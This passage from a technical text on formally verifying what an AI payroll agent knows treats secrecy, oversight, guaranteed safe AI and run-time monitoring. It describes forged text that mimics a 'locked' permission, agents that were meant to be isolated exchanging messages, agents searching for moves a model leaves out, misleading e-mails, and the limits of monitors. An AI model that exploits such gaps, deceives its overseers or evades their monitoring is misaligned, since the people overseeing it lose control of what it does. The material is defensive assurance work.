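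Secrecy does need the knowledge operator. Suppose a second agent plans shifts and must never learn anyone's salary. It learns a salary unless some other possible history, with a different salary, would have looked the same to it. A formula evaluated on one history at a time cannot express this comparison.

Requirements about oversight often need it too. If an auditor sees only that a record has changed, the auditor can't tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones, and the probability of ever knowing that an unauthorised change has occurred is 0. If the log also records when managers withdraw approvals, the auditor can know at once.

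| Requirement | Knowledge operator needed? |
|---|---|
| The agent acts only on known permission. | no, if the limit on unauthorised actions is exactly 0 |
| Another agent never learns a secret. | yes |
| A supervisor comes to know of a fault before it does damage. | yes, unless a separate check has shown that the alarm sounds only when there is a fault |
| At most 1% of approvals lead to an unauthorised change. | no |
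| The task finishes within 100 ticks with probability at least 0.95. | no |

### What a model checker adds to the evidence

The fault in the first design is hard to find by testing. An engineer who ran 100 test approvals would have a 37% chance of seeing no unauthorised change. If managers withdrew approvals a hundred times less often, 100 tests would miss the fault 99% of the time. A model checker finds the fault in both cases, and its counterexample shows the order of events that leads to the unauthorised change.

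Writing the model forces the engineer to state assumptions that a test plan can leave implicit, for example that managers cannot withdraw a locked approval. A reviewer can then dispute each assumption separately.

The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Without the lock, if the manager withdraws with probability w at each tick when the agent does other work, the probability of an unauthorised change is 0.5w / (1 + w), which stays within 1% only if w is at most 0.0204. A small error in the estimate of 0.02 could therefore invalidate the result. At w = 0.03, for example, the probability would be 0.0146.

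With the lock, the result is the same for every w. Knowledge of a basic fact depends on which moves are possible and on what the agent sees, but not on the probabilities of those moves. To verify such a claim, an engineer needs a complete list of possible moves, since a single missing move can refute the claim, however rare it is. The engineer does not need failure rates, which are often the hardest data to get. Verifying a claim such as "the supervisor knows that success has probability at least 0.8" requires both the list and the rates.

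### When the model does not match the system

Logging cannot prove that a list of moves is complete, so the engineer can include every move that the system does not prevent, even if nobody has observed it. Extra moves can only add reachable states, and these can only reduce what the agent knows. If the agent in the enlarged model knows that it is authorised, it also knows this in the real system, as long as the enlarged model contains everything that can happen.

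Including extra states as a precaution is dangerous when checking secrecy, because they make an observer seem to know less. Suppose only one pay grade comes with a company car, but the model allows two. In the model, an observer who sees the car can't tell which grade the employee has, although a real observer could. An engineer who checks secrecy should therefore include only alternatives that can really occur. A model that is safe to use for one claim in an assurance case may be unsafe for another.

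A model that fits today may stop fitting when the developer retrains the language model or changes its prompt. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) describes failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations before restoring it. One of the four main claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that the system will not become significantly less honest during deployment. The safety case relies on continued training to keep this true.

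An assurance case can name the version it covers and list the changes that require a new check. Repeating the check takes little computation if the model is small, but collecting new logs of the agent's behaviour takes longer. In the payroll example, the lock makes most of this work unnecessary. A retrained language model may request locks at the wrong time or fail to finish its tasks, but the claim about authorised changes still holds because the records system enforces it.

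### When the agent does not work out what it knows

Logical omniscience, the assumption that agents know everything their information implies, is false of people, programs and language models. Suppose that instead of a "locked" message, the payroll agent receives a 400-page access policy that determines whether each change is permitted. Under this assumption, the agent knows whether each change is authorised even if it never reads the policy. An agent that changed records at random and happened to make only permitted changes would therefore satisfy the claim that it changes records only when it knows it is authorised.

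How much this matters depends on the role of knowledge in the argument. In the payroll claim, knowledge is a condition for acting. Whatever an agent knows is true, so if K(authorised) holds at every change, every change is authorised, whether or not the agent reasoned well. The claim can safely be used as a statement about outcomes, but not as evidence of the quality of the agent's judgement.

The assumption is harmful when an argument relies on knowledge leading to action. Showing that the supervisor will know of the fault within three ticks does not show that it will stop the machine, because the facts may be spread over a long log that it never puts together. A designer can avoid this problem by replacing "knows" with a testable event, such as an alarm that appears whenever the relevant facts are present. The checker then verifies that the alarm sounds only when there is a fault, and tests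 establish that the supervisor responds to it.

Logical omniscience is a cautious assumption for secrecy, because if an observer who draws every possible conclusion cannot learn a secret, a weaker one with the same information can't either. But it can be too cautious. With public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so an observer who holds both "knows" the message, even though finding it might take longer than the age of the universe. Modellers usually avoid this by treating an encrypted message as a symbol that reveals nothing without the private key. The secrecy result then depends on the assumption that nobody can break the encryption.

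### When agents see more or less than the model allows

A knowledge claim can also fail because the modeller was wrong about what an agent observes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A model that gave each agent only its own observations would have been wrong about which states the agents could tell apart.

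An unexpected channel lets agents tell more states apart, which splits equivalence classes. This alone does not harm the payroll claim, because an agent with more information still knows that it is authorised, but it can invalidate a secrecy claim. It also undermines results about uniform schedulers, because agents that share information can coordinate in ways that the model excludes, and a bound on the probability of harm may no longer hold. An engineer who suspects hidden channels can use the bound for unrestricted schedulers, which covers agents that see the whole state.

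Errors in the other direction merge classes. Suppose the records system does not enforce the lock, and an attacker can put text in a document that looks to the agent exactly like the message "locked". The class then contains a state where the approval is invalid, so the agent never knows that it is authorised, even if only one message in a million is forged. If the rest of the system works, the risk of acting on a forgery is tiny, and a bound on that risk is more informative than the failed knowledge claim. An assurance case for an agent that reads untrusted text should therefore either require that permissions arrive through a channel outsiders cannot write to, or state a probability instead of a knowledge claim.

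Evidence about the partition has to come from how the system is built and from attempts to break the partition, because logs record only the channels that agents have used, not others they could find.

### What developers and regulators ask for now

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

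OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend reviewing training data, attacking the agents' sandboxes to find weaknesses, storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and monitoring agents live. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and for each manager to have a veto. Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. None of the measures in these three accounts is a formal proof or a check of what an agent knows.

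By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that one of these assessors, Apollo Research, will examine. Three concern whether models have had reasons to work against their developers, do so under testing, or have tried to during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable, which is close to a claim that a supervisor would come to know of the subversion. Apollo will examine this claim using evidence from training, safety tests and internal use, without a formal model of what the supervisor observes.

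Legal duties also allow different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. The company draws its evidence from evaluations, research literature, experts and monitoring after release.

Standards for other autonomous and safety-critical systems are more explicit about assurance. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around a safety case and does not prescribe any particular technology. In aviation, the supplement DO-333 allows developers to replace some software tests with formal analysis. A model-checking result could therefore serve as evidence in an established assurance process, but the developer would have to explain why the knowledge formula captures the hazard.

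### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much larger role for formal methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system's environment behaves, including every future effect that is relevant to safety.
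- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The payroll example is a small instance of this scheme, with the Markov chain as the world model, the formula as the specification and the model checker as the verifier. But the records system has only a few relevant states, and "authorised" has an exact meaning there. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can write adequate world models and specifications for agents that act in the open world.

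Suppose the payroll agent can also send e-mails to staff who have their own access to the records. The world model must then cover how people react to its messages. If the model allows them to do anything, it is certainly broad enough, but the upper limit on the probability of an unauthorised change is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the engineer assumes that the agent sends a misleading e-mail with probability at most 0.01, and that a recipient acts on one with probability at most 0.05, the limit drops to 0.0005. This limit is useful, but it depends on two estimates about behaviour, and the second could become invalid if the agent learns to write more persuasively.

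The example also shows why a capable agent is a harder case than a machine that wears out. An agent that gains from breaking a rule may search for moves that the model omits, so a mistake that would rarely matter under random wear can become the most likely way for the guarantee to fail.

Supporters can partly answer this objection from the proposal itself. The world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the operating environment require. It should overestimate what can happen where possible, and the guarantee can rest on a set of models instead of a single one. An engineer who is unsure how likely people are to react to an e-mail in a particular way could therefore use an interval for that probability and report the worst case. The interval covers uncertainty about how likely a known reaction is, but it does not account for reactions that nobody thought of.

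The proposal is also easier to defend if the verified component is a simple guard between the agent and the world. Engineers can verify that a records system rejects changes made without a lock, even though they can't exhaustively verify a large language model. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a similar strategy to set upper limits on policy violations. Such results support guarantees about specific actions in well-defined systems, but not a guarantee that an agent's advice is harmless, because that harm depends on people the guard doesn't control.

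Faster proof-writing would solve only part of the problem. If AI systems could write models and proofs, a small trusted program could check the proofs, as with the certificates for hitting probabilities, but no such program can check that a model has left nothing out. Omissions are also a concern if, as OpenAI commented, each level of capability brings new complexity, because a model of last year's agent may omit what this year's agent can do.

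### Proof before deployment and monitoring afterwards

Run-time monitoring observes the real system while it operates, so it can detect events that the designer's model left out. A design-time check covers behaviour that has not happened yet, including behaviour too rare to appear in tests. A proof fails without warning when its assumptions are false, while a monitor fails when it misses a problem or reacts too late.

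According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every sampled *token*, or piece of text. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

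At 10,000 changes a day, the payroll agent would make about 208 changes in 30 minutes. A 30-minute delay may be acceptable if the company can reverse the changes before payday, but not if each change immediately sends money abroad. In that case, something has to block the change before it happens.

Alerts also leave the people who receive them uncertain. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and a monitor flags 99% of violations and 1% of harmless actions. Then only about one alert in a hundred concerns a real violation. OpenAI's rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries allows for this uncertainty. Help Net Security reports that the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so they don't need to know that a violation occurred before pausing it.

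A knowledge claim is difficult to monitor directly because it depends on states the system might have been in but wasn't, and a monitor observes only what happens in the actual run. However, a design-time check can identify the local states in which the agent has the required knowledge, so the monitor needs only a list of those states. In the payroll example, the list has one entry, "locked", and the monitor can block every change the agent attempts in any other local state.

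The monitor should also check whether the assumptions behind that list hold. A withdrawal during a lock would show that the model is wrong even if it caused no unauthorised change, and the company could suspend the agent before the error did harm. This works less well for secrecy, because an observer who has found a hidden channel need not do anything visible with it.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A formal check could help by determining whether the monitor's observations distinguish safe states from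 dangerous ones in a given model of the system. If a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same observations, even a better classifier cannot tell them apart, and the developer has to give the monitor more to observe.
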